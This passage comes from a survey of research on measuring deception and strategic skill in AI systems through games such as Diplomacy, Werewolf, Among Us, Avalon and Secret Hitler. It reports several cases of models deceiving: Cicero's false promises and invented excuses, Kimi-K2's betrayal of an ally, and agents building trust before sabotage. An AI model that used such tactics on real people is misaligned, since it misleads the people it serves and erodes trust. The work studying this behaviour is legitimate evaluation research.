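Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Nobody told its 82 opponents that they were playing a program, and none of them wrote anything during the games to suggest they had noticed, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so equal players would average 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

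Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped to hide Cicero's mistakes. The five-minute limit probably also helped Cicero because a person has to hold up to six conversations and work out orders in that time. Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, and had no model of how it might strengthen or damage a relationship over the rest of the game. Strong human players care a great deal about this, so it is surprising that Cicero did so well without it.

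### How much the talking helped

One explanation is that Cicero won through tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) by having Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four played in silence. Those three used ordinary English in 60 games. In another 60, only the content about game actions got through. In the last 60, their messages were replaced with random ones from old games. Wongkamjan and colleagues then estimated how many supply centres each kind of communication was worth, adjusting for the country each copy played.

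Of the forms of conversation, messages restricted to game actions gave the best result, adding about 0.2 supply centres for a copy of Cicero compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither form of meaningful conversation was reliably better than random text. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6), 14 times the gain from the best form of conversation.

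This experiment leaves open whether conversation helps Cicero against people. Copies with the same planner can probably predict one another fairly well without talking, so they have less to learn from messages than strangers do. The interval also includes a gain of nearly one supply centre, which could decide a close game.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums, paying them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. The players knew that they would face a program but not which countries it controlled. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 even if all the players had been equally good. The supply centre counts are clearer evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria,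 compared with 1.0 for people, and 6.9 as Turkey, compared with 1.1. As Italy, it did hardly better than people, averaging 4.1 to their 3.9.

Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the orders they were planning to give, and Wongkamjan and colleagues read Cicero's plans from its logs. The researchers used a program to extract proposed moves from the messages. They counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and then did not order it, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

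| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people, although both tried in about 8% of their messages. Cicero got better results on the board, so its advantage must have come mostly from its choice of moves. It might have persuaded more people if they hadn't suspected it was a program. By the end of a game, players were fairly good at spotting Cicero, with an F-score of 0.81 (a measure that combines how many copies they found with how often their guesses were right), and some may have resisted its suggestions for that reason.

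The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. Wongkamjan and colleagues checked about 4,800 messages by hand and found that the detector had caught 71% of the broken commitments, but only 51% of the messages it flagged were real cases. The detector also missed false offers of alliance, which don't commit anyone to a particular move.

The human players also labelled their own lies and marked the messages they believed to be lies. They suspected 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. They were poor at detecting even each other's lies, identifying only five of 45. They told Cicero 273 lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these two totals as 0.6% and 3.7% of all the messages people sent, but people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as they wrote to each other. People lied in about 2% of their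 messages to each other and about 5% of their messages to Cicero, so they did lie to Cicero more readily, but the difference is smaller than the published percentages imply.

Cicero's wins therefore support the objection that a game score does not show which skill produced it. In the previous section's invented formula, the weight on tactics appears to be very high, at least for Cicero.

Among human players, conversation correlates weakly with success. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight negotiating tactics in human games from webDiplomacy. All eight correlated with gains in supply centres over the game year, including discussing specific moves (0.24), building rapport (0.20) and sharing personal thoughts (0.13). Statistical models that used the tactics and message length predicted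 gains with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. Some of the causation may run the other way, because a player in a strong position has more to offer and will find more people willing to talk.

### Whether Cicero deceived

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute this in *AI Deception* (2023). They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. This definition does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions of its own.

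Park and colleagues searched the published game records for counterexamples. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the promise after planning the attack. In another game Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and said it had expected Russia to attack first. When a player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute technical failure, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

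Cicero's design suggests less deliberate explanations for some of this behavior. The filter that compared messages with intended moves missed about a third of the mismatches, so a false promise to England could have slipped through. Promises about later turns reflected what people tend to do in such positions, and the planner could choose a different move when the time came. The remark about a girlfriend most likely imitates what people write when they have been away. Park and colleagues can reply that England lost its territory either way, and that for judging risk it matters more whether a system regularly misleads people than whether it planned to. But a handful of examples does not show how regularly Cicero misled people. Nor does the low rate of broken commitments in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, since their detector compared promised moves with actual moves and could not detect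 most other ways of misleading someone.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, describes one of these other ways in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned something that an ally would dislike, its language model drafted honest messages about the plan, but the filter for strategic value rejected them all, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn it often apologised, saying that it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up this excuse from people who used it after going silent themselves. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player, and Cicero kept both the ally and the improved position.

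Cicero misled people, though none of its components was designed to. The language model drafted honest messages, and the filter kept Cicero from giving away its plans, as its designers intended. Testing either component separately might well have revealed no problem. The misleading behaviour appeared only when the components worked together against people who had something to lose, which supports testing complete play better than most of the general arguments for it do.

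Deception in Diplomacy does not require words. Dharna and colleagues also report Zijlstra's experience with Diplodocus, Meta's no-press program from the same year. In one game, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home provinces in Austria. It then appeared to make peace by repeatedly supporting his units when they did not need support. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Zijlstra may have read more intention into those moves than there was, but they still misled him. No-press Diplomacy therefore tests more than tactics, since players still have to work out whom to trust.

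### General language models at the same board

Cicero could only play Diplomacy, whereas the harness that Duffy and colleagues built lets general language models play it without special training. The harness describes the map in text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring territories, the nearest enemy units, the nearest supply centres to capture and the legal orders. It also gives each model its recent orders, its private diary and its ratings of every other country on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. In each turn, the models exchange messages, summarise the results in their diaries and then write their orders. If a reply is late or unreadable, the harness asks again and eventually orders the unit to hold its position, so formatting errors can make a model's play look timid.

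For their main comparison, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The games ran until 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of messages per turn. The score for a game was

score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win),

where Y_alive is the year of elimination or, for a survivor, the final year, and SC is the number of supply centres held at that point. W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards early wins. The published averages imply that Duffy and colleagues counted years from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with 10 centres scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Simply surviving with the three centres that France starts with is worth 28. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average in the published table, at 41.2, and Google's Gemma 3 12B had the lowest,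 at 29.4, which is barely better than sitting still.

Across 12 models, Diplomacy scores correlated at 0.651 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that general ability carries over to the game. With so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.89, so the relationship could be weak or very strong. There were also large exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest Arena rating of the 12 but scored 38.1, ahead of Qwen3-235B, which had one of the higher Arena ratings and scored 35.4. The correlation also can't show whether the game measures anything beyond general ability.

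The score partly measures how reliably a model writes valid orders. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. For most models, the number of invalid orders rose as they acquired more units, so success made the game harder for them in a way that has little to do with strategy. The number hardly rose for o3.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a Diplomacy variant set in Warring States China and played by seven copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The map has 46 territories and 27 supply centres, and a player needs 14 centres to win outright. Memorised European openings are useless on this map, but a game among seven copies of one model cannot show how that model compares with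 others. Other researchers have adapted language models to Diplomacy. According to Duffy and colleagues, Richelieu (2024) improves through self-play and DipLLM through a little extra training on the game.

### What changed the results

Duffy and colleagues noticed that o3 kept good relations with its neighbours even after building a large army, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did not. They suspected that these friendships limited o3's results, since a player with many allies has fewer places to attack, so they repeated the test without messages. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in these no-press games (p = 0.021), compared with only 0.65 points when the models could talk (p = 0.79).

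The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they appear to. One gap is statistically significant and the other is not, but this does not mean that the two gaps differ significantly from each other. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a change of this size would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Even if messages did narrow the gap, they might have helped Kimi-K2 rather than restrained o3.

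Changing the prompt had a much clearer effect. Weaker models often ordered their units to hold, which rarely achieves anything. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three stages. The first version told models to support their own attacks first, and the second said that nearly every hold was a wasted turn. The third required models to list the centres they would capture and told them that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games in ten with the original prompt and nine in ten with the third version, the jump mentioned in the previous section. It also captured nearly twice as many supply centres. Even with so few games, a difference in wins this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

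Duffy and colleagues nevertheless used plain prompts in their main comparison, because they wanted to see how models behave by default. Plain prompts are better suited to studying propensity than to studying capability.

The researchers found other useful changes by replaying single turns, a method they call Critical State Analysis. They save a position from an interesting moment in a game and have the models play that turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This uses about one eightieth of the text that the same number of complete games would. When Devstral-Small played every country, it gave more successful orders if the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list, included 12 examples, and left out the history of earlier orders. The replays isolate one decision while keeping the setting of a real game, but they cannot show whether a lie told on that turn would hurt the liar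 later in the game.

### Persuasion and broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also used replays to study persuasion. They set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and instructed the model playing Turkey to improve relations in a single round of negotiation. They told it which method to use, such as reason, a sincere apology, a lie, or an appeal to empathy or fairness, and ran 20 trials of each method. Mistral-Small played the other countries, and an attempt succeeded if one of them stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

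Lies and apologies worked much better than the other three methods, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success. Unlike a game score, these results compare the models on a specific skill, persuasion. But they come from tests on one small model, which may be easy to persuade, and they measure what that model wrote about Turkey, not whether it stopped attacking.

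In complete games, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. These rates are not directly comparable with the rate of about 1% for people and Cicero, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, most of which contain no promise. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another country's units, but 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

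Duffy and colleagues think this shows some understanding of strategic trade-offs, because supporting someone uses up a unit and staying neutral does not. But incompetence would produce much the same pattern. Support orders are the hardest to write correctly, and only about half of the models' orders to support a move succeeded. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, even if the model had meant to help and wrote an invalid order. To distinguish betrayal from incompetence, researchers could compare each broken promise with the private diary, in which the models had to record whether they intended to keep their agreements.

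One diary does point to deliberate betrayal. Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy withdraw its armies and threatened war if it refused. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied. France invaded anyway, and Kimi-K2's diary described the move on Rome as a way to disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion. In another game, o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2's Turkey in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 gave up the city although it could have defended it, and offered o3 intelligence about Italy after o3 had conquered the rest of Turkey's territory. These are only two games, played from different positions, but watching just one of them would give a very misleading picture of how Kimi-K2 treats other players.

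### What complete play can and cannot show

Some skills in Diplomacy are hard to test apart from the game because they depend on one another. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this for lie detection in *Should I Trust You?*. They used Cicero's value function to estimate three things about each proposal: how attractive it would be if the proposer were sincere, how much the recipient would lose if the proposer were not, and how much the proposer would gain if the recipient complied. A classifier combined these estimates with the wording of the message, and 95% of the messages it flagged as lies were lies. A small language model that judged the messages directly, given a summary of the board and a prediction of the sender's moves, flagged nearly half of them. Only 8% were lies, so most of its flags were wrong. A player has to know what an offer is worth to recognise that it is too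 good to be true, and a test of lie detection that leaves out the board would miss this.

Playing the full game can therefore show that a system combines its skills well enough to beat particular opponents, and it can expose behaviour that nobody thought to test for, such as Cicero's convenient silences. To find out how much each skill contributes, researchers have to change one part of the system and play again. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed having Cicero play people again while sending them only information about moves. If it won as often as before, its fluent English would have contributed little to its victories over people.

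Even a full account of how a system wins at Diplomacy would leave its hazard uncertain, because the skills that matter most in the game may be useless elsewhere. Cicero's planner can reason only about armies and fleets on one map, and its persuasion was only about half as effective as that of the people it beat. General language models write invalid orders and need to be told to attack, but any skill they have at persuasion and deception could work on any subject. Cicero would probably have beaten every model in Duffy and colleagues' comparison, so ranking the systems by Diplomacy results would probably have put the least hazardous one first.

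## Hidden-role games: Werewolf, Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower

Cicero beat people at Diplomacy mostly by choosing better moves. Choosing better moves helps less in hidden-role games, because players act mainly by talking and voting, and a werewolf who cannot lie will usually lose. A win in one of these games should therefore be better evidence of skill at deception than a win at Diplomacy. But players also win because their opponents are easy to fool, or because the game can be won without fooling anybody.

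### Tournaments scored by wins

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf in which every role has a special power. The evil players know one another from the start, and one of them, the Demon, secretly kills a player each night. Each day, the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon before the Demon kills them off. Many good players' powers give them information, but it can be false because an evil player has interfered or because of the rules themselves.

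For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 on 386 games between language models. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first. It finished about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, so it should win about 92% of games between the two.

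In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. One of the Demon's teammates was the Baron, whose power did not depend on staying alive. The Baron privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, because it was "expendable" and an Undertaker, a good role that learns the true role of an executed player, might then back up the Demon's story. The Demon did so, and the village executed the Baron. A real Undertaker then announced that the dead player had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and survived until the evil team won.

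The Demon's accusation was true. It lied only about how it knew, and relied on an honest opponent to provide the proof. To think of this plan, the Baron had to know how much its own death would hurt its team, predict what another player would learn from it, and judge how the rest of the village would interpret that information. A test that asked a model to write a convincing lie would measure very little of this.

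Patel chose the games that impressed him, so they are evidence that models can run such schemes but not of how often they do. He also found that the models are still limited in long-horizon strategy and reasoning.

Google DeepMind's Game Arena uses ordinary Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on its leaderboard of 22 January 2026, and Kelly credits them with noticing when a player's votes contradict the player's public claims. The leaderboard gives each model an "equilibrium rating" instead of an Elo rating. Ratings of this type generally treat the choice of which model to enter as a game, find an equilibrium mix of models, and score each model by how it does against that mix. In the earlier example of three models that beat each other in a circle, extra copies of B raised A's win rate. Equilibrium ratings avoid this weakness of ordinary ratings because all the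 copies of B together get the same weight in the mix that B had alone, so A's rating doesn't change.

Google's stated safety aim for the Werewolf benchmark is to help build agents that protect people against bad actors. A developer with that aim would want a model to be good at detecting deception, and would want to know if it was also good at deceiving. The developer cannot tell from a single combined rating which of the two a model is good at.

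### Scoring what players say

Some researchers have therefore scored the conversation as well as the result. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play eight-player Werewolf with two werewolves. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players privately judged the same statement. In principle, this gives separate measures of how often models deceive and how well they detect deception.

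The results are much less useful than the design. The summary reports a data set of 7,320 statements from 100 games, in which werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The detailed tables cover only 324 statements, about ten games' worth at the reported average of 32.4 per game. The speakers labelled about 70% of these statements deceptive. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. The models seem to have counted ordinary caution as deception, so the labels do not separate liars from honest players.

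This also undermines the detection figures. Agarwal and colleagues report that when observers called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time. But by the speakers' own account, about 72% of the judged statements were deceptive, so flagging statements at random would have been just as accurate. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that observers miss omissions more easily than fabrications, but in their table, observers flagged 57.5% of omissions and only 40.1% of fabrications.

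In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) used a separate model, rather than the players, to label deception. They ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, in which crewmates do tasks around a map while one or more impostors secretly kill them. When somebody finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. Copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 played all the roles, in groups of four to eight. Google's Gemini then sorted deceptive statements into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (being vague in a misleading way). On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the two humans agreed with each other.

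Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements and falsification only 2.2%. An impostor was far more likely to say that it had been near the storage room and had not really seen what happened than to invent an alibi. Equivocation accounted for 93.4% of deception in winning games and 90.5% in losing games, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The amount of each kind of deception did not predict who won either. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections (a correlation of about 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Part of this correlation may only reflect longer games, since more ejections require more meetings and so more talk.

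The experiment does not show that lying is unhelpful in Among Us. Outright lies were so rare that their effect would have been hard to detect, and statements were classified by type of deception, not by how well it was carried out. The experiment also used a single family of fairly weak models. Llama 3.2's preference for vagueness may come from training that discourages false statements, as Milkowski and Weninger suggest. The elaborate false identities in Patel's games indicate that any such effect has largely disappeared in newer models, at least when a game calls for lying.

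In most of these experiments, players remember nothing from earlier games, whereas people in an organisation deal with the same colleagues for years. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied agents that remember earlier games of Avalon. In Avalon, a good majority tries to complete missions, while hidden evil players try to join the mission teams and sabotage the missions. Five agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, played 50 games in a row. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which they could read in later games.

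The agents formed reputations, citing earlier games 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela counted the complimentary words in their notes after 20 games and compared the two most praised players with the two least praised. Over the rest of the series, the most praised pair received 150 places on approved missions, 46% more than the least praised pair's 103. Since all five agents were the same model, a good reputation may have reflected little more than having drawn good roles more often. That would be a poor reason to trust a player, because players draw new roles every game. One agent warned that relying on past games "can be a trap if either of you rolled evil this time".

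Ellawela also varied how long the model could think before acting. Evil players let early missions succeed, apparently to earn trust before sabotaging later ones, in nine of twelve games at medium or high effort and in none of six at low effort. The study's main comparison instead uses a low-effort rate of 36%, which comes from 76 other games. The matched games are few, but a difference this large would arise only about 1% of the time if effort made no difference. An evaluator who ran the model only at its lowest effort setting could therefore have missed the strategy.

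### Comparisons with people

None of these results shows whether models deceive better or worse than people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared the two using Mafia, the original version of Werewolf. They ran 35 games, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafia, and let the players speak whenever they chose instead of taking turns. For the human games, they took 28 usable ones from an existing collection played by people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript, with the roles removed, up to the end of a given day and named two suspects. The researchers counted the mafia as better deceivers in whichever set of games GPT-4-Turbo had more trouble finding them.

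| | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member identified | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both mafia members identified | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The difference is too small to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive better than people. They did not test it for significance, and a rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the 6.4-point gap in the first row at about −8 to 20 points. The interval should be wider still, because the calculation treats transcripts of the same game on different days as independent. The result also reverses on the fourth day, when the detector found at least one mafia member in 78% of the games between models and 62.5% of those between people, though only 17 games lasted that long.

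The transcripts also differed in ways unrelated to deception. The models wrote an average of 269 messages per game, each about 110 words long, while people wrote 73 messages of about six words, so the detector had roughly 70 times as much text in the games between models. Kao and colleagues reply that the detector did better on later days, when it had more text. But later days also bring more votes and killings, which may explain the improvement.

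Language models look weaker in Secret Hitler, where a liberal majority plays against a hidden fascist minority whose central player is Hitler. Each round, the players elect a government, which chooses a policy in secret, so a fascist who passes a fascist policy can claim to have had no choice. In *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen, Bauer (2025) compared language models' play with that of simple rule-based programs and of people playing each other.

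Models playing fascists usually hurt their own side's position. They often gave away hidden information and failed to sustain a deception, and their games were about 40% shorter than people's. Llama 3.1 70B cast the same vote as expert human players 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the rule-based program and about 50% for a coin toss. Asking the models to reason in writing or giving them a memory did not help, and lowered the fascists' win rates by up to 23.2%. A shorter version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026), repeats the conclusion that the models had a gap between conversational ability and strategic depth. Bauer and five colleagues have since published ParliamentBench, a further study of reasoning and deception. It is cited in *Fig* (2026), a paper on automatically eliciting behaviour from groups of AI agents.

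The Mafia and Secret Hitler results are compatible. Kao and colleagues' detector had little to judge besides how players talked and voted, and models are good at sounding like the other players. In Secret Hitler, a fascist's story also has to fit the policies that the others can see, round after round. A model could easily sound like the other players but fail to keep its story consistent with those policies. However, these models were from 2024, and the evil teams in Patel's tournament kept their stories consistent over several days of questioning.

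*Beyond Survival* (2025) grades models' speeches and votes in Werewolf against those of skilled human players, whose games its researchers selected and checked by hand. This method avoids giving a model credit for beating weak opponents, though it may penalise a model for a good strategy that people do not use.

### Deceivers, detectors and gullible opponents

A single rating for a hidden-role game combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception, and the two matter very differently for safety. Suppose that each model has a separate Elo-style rating for each skill, and that an evil team's chance of winning depends on the gap between its deception rating and its opponents' detection rating.

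| Model | Deceiving | Detecting |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Y | 1,400 | 1,600 |

When X plays evil against Y, both models have a score of 1,600 for their roles, so each wins half the time. When they swap roles, both have a score of 1,400, and each again wins half the time. The two models therefore get the same overall rating. Against a village with an average detecting score of 1,500, however, X would win 64% of its games as the evil team and Y only 36%.

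Patel's result is lopsided enough to rule out some explanations of this kind. If Astra beats Opus 4.6 in 92% of games while playing each side equally often, it must win at least 84% of its games as the evil team, since it can win at most 100% as the good team. But that 84% might be due in large part to Opus 4.6's weakness at detecting evil players, or to rules that favour the evil side. To find out, one would need to know how often an evil team of Opus 4.6 beats a good team of Opus 4.6. If that rate is also 84%, the result is no evidence that Astra deceives better than Opus 4.6.

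Rating each role separately is an obvious improvement, and Foaster's Werewolf benchmark, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, does this. *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of games, also measures particular behaviours, such as how often players vote for a real werewolf. Even with separate ratings, a model may win often as an impostor without being good at deception. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games of Among Us. At fixed points in every meeting, the software prompted the players to state what they believed about each other's roles. Mirakhor used the answers to measure how well crewmates identified impostors and how well impostors misled crewmates, then compared these skills with ratings based on wins.

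The crewmates' ratings correlated closely with their skill at detection (0.81), but the impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their skill at deception (0.22). With 20 models, the usual 95% interval for the second figure runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, which allows for a moderate relationship but not a close one. Other methods of calculating the ratings gave no higher correlation with deception. Impostors' ratings correlated better with survival, at 0.47, though this still left most of the variation unexplained. Impostors in Among Us can win by killing people where nobody is watching, and a model that does this well has little need to persuade anyone. This is the same problem that Cicero posed, in a game that people chose partly because it seemed to require deception.

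In Mirakhor's games between copies of the same model, models that were better at identifying impostors tended to do worse as impostors (a correlation of −0.62). Self-play would produce this pattern even if detecting and deceiving were unrelated skills, because a good detector's impostors have to fool a whole crew of good detectors. A developer who tested a good detector only against copies of itself might therefore wrongly judge it a harmless liar.

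One remedy is to test detection without asking the same system to deceive. *AVCORP* (2026) gives one agent in a game of Avalon the role of Investigator, who speaks last and has to work out from the other players' discussion who is deceiving whom. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) makes detection harder by adding a jester, who gains from looking suspicious. Villagers can no longer win just by voting for the most suspicious player, and have to work out why someone is acting suspiciously.

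Deception is harder to measure separately because it requires someone to deceive. In another of Patel's games, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good team had found the Demon, and one of the Demon's teammates, who would secretly inherit the role, also called for the Demon's execution. She persuaded the village that if the game continued after the execution, they should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. He really was the Saint, a good player whose execution loses the game for his side, and he accepted the bargain because he was sure that the Demon's death would end the game. The trap was clever, but an experienced human player would know that an evil teammate can sometimes replace a dead Demon, and might have refused.

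*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes experiments with So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed so that players have to betray each other to win. Nobody has a hidden role in it, but lying is just as useful. In 146 games between models, Gemini invented fake institutions to manipulate its opponents, and won 70% of the more complex games. When 605 people then played against the models, the people won 88.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model can dominate other models by deceiving them and still be poor at deceiving people. It is weak evidence about how the models would do against unsuspecting colleagues, because people who know they are facing a program in a game about betrayal are presumably on their guard.

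### Playing a liar and telling a lie

Many studies count everything an evil player says as deception. Kao and colleagues, for example, define everything the mafia say as a lie. But werewolves often tell the truth, and villagers often say false things by mistake. Werewolves also know who their teammates are and have different things to talk about, so they may sound different from villagers even when nobody is lying.

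*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Simple text classifiers told the wolf side from ordinary villagers with about 88% accuracy, but they had probably learned what each role tends to talk about rather than signs of lying. Similar classifiers were about 90% accurate at telling ordinary villagers from good players with special roles, such as the seer, even though neither of those groups was on the lying side.

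To reduce this problem, Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, adjusting for the model and the length of each statement. Wolves still used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, and human raters found them more inclined to over-explain and to present themselves as trustworthy. Five language models, each given a few labelled examples and then one statement at a time, guessed the speaker's side correctly 61% to 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Wolves also appeared to use more emotional language, but this difference disappeared when the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence") was excluded.

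Cui and colleagues then gave six models the same public conversation and asked them for the next statement. When told they were wolves who should speak like villagers, the models used more words expressing certainty than when told they were villagers. The instructions were also worded differently, so the role alone may not explain the difference. Still, changing the prompt was enough to produce one of the supposed signs of lying. A lie told because the role requires it is also weak evidence that a model tends to deceive, so in *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues study deception without an assigned role.

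Researchers who defend these games can answer that deception is even harder to measure elsewhere. In ordinary conversation, they can't be certain what a speaker believes or is trying to achieve, so they often can't check a suspected lie. Ellawela points out that the roles in Avalon are a known ground truth, so researchers can measure precisely how well players detect the other side. Bauer makes a similar case for Secret Hitler, arguing that persuasion and deception online involve too many things that researchers cannot control.

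The reply is convincing for detection, because a player's guess about who is evil is either right or wrong. For deception, the role establishes a motive, but researchers still need to know whether a statement misled anyone. Mirakhor's version of Among Us helps by recording where every player went, so researchers can check an alibi. Checking facts would not have exposed Patel's Demon, however, because its accusation was true. The deception lay in what the other players came to believe, which researchers can measure only by asking them, as Mirakhor did, or by recording how they intend to vote before and after each speech, as Foaster does. Both methods test deception separately within a complete game, so they keep the pressure and opposition that defenders of whole games value without relying on the final result to show which skill produced it.

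## Negotiation games and small games with known solutions

Nobody can calculate the best way to play Werewolf or Diplomacy, so researchers can only score players by comparing them with one another. In a small enough game, a computer can work out the best play exactly. Testers can then measure a model against a standard that doesn't depend on the other players, and they can design each game to test a single skill.

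The standard for good play is usually an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One of them wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time, at random. If the player who wants a match shows heads 60% of the time, the other can show tails every time and win 0.2 points a round on average. Exploitability is the amount that players could gain from such replies, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

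Equilibrium play is safe but often not the most profitable. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin each round breaks even on average against an opponent who always shows heads, while a player who notices the pattern can win every round from then on. A model may therefore deviate from equilibrium because it plays badly or because it is exploiting a pattern in its opponent's play, and the second would be more worrying.

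### Textbook games and unfamiliar ones

By 2024, researchers were testing language models on collections of games, including GameBench (described earlier) and GTBench. GTBench used ten games, and the best models of the time failed at many of them. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) studied models that play the same game repeatedly. In several studies, including this one, models often departed from the best play.

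In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that many such tests use famous or very simple games whose solutions a model may have memorised. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored perfectly on the textbook games they tried. They then gave it tables of random payoffs, with no name or story, in which one player's gain was the other's loss. An answer passed if its exploitability was below 0.10 on their scale. In matching pennies, this would allow one player to show heads between 30% and 70% of the time, as long as the other player's strategy was correct.

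The model passed in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, counting the best of four attempts. A crude rule that always picks the action with the least bad worst case passed in 72%, 74% and 28%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the model's success rate in two-action games from 34% to 10%, so it was probably matching patterns instead of calculating. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, did worse overall, but only 8% of its answers were in the required format, so its score doesn't show how well it reasoned.

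### A bluffing game worked through

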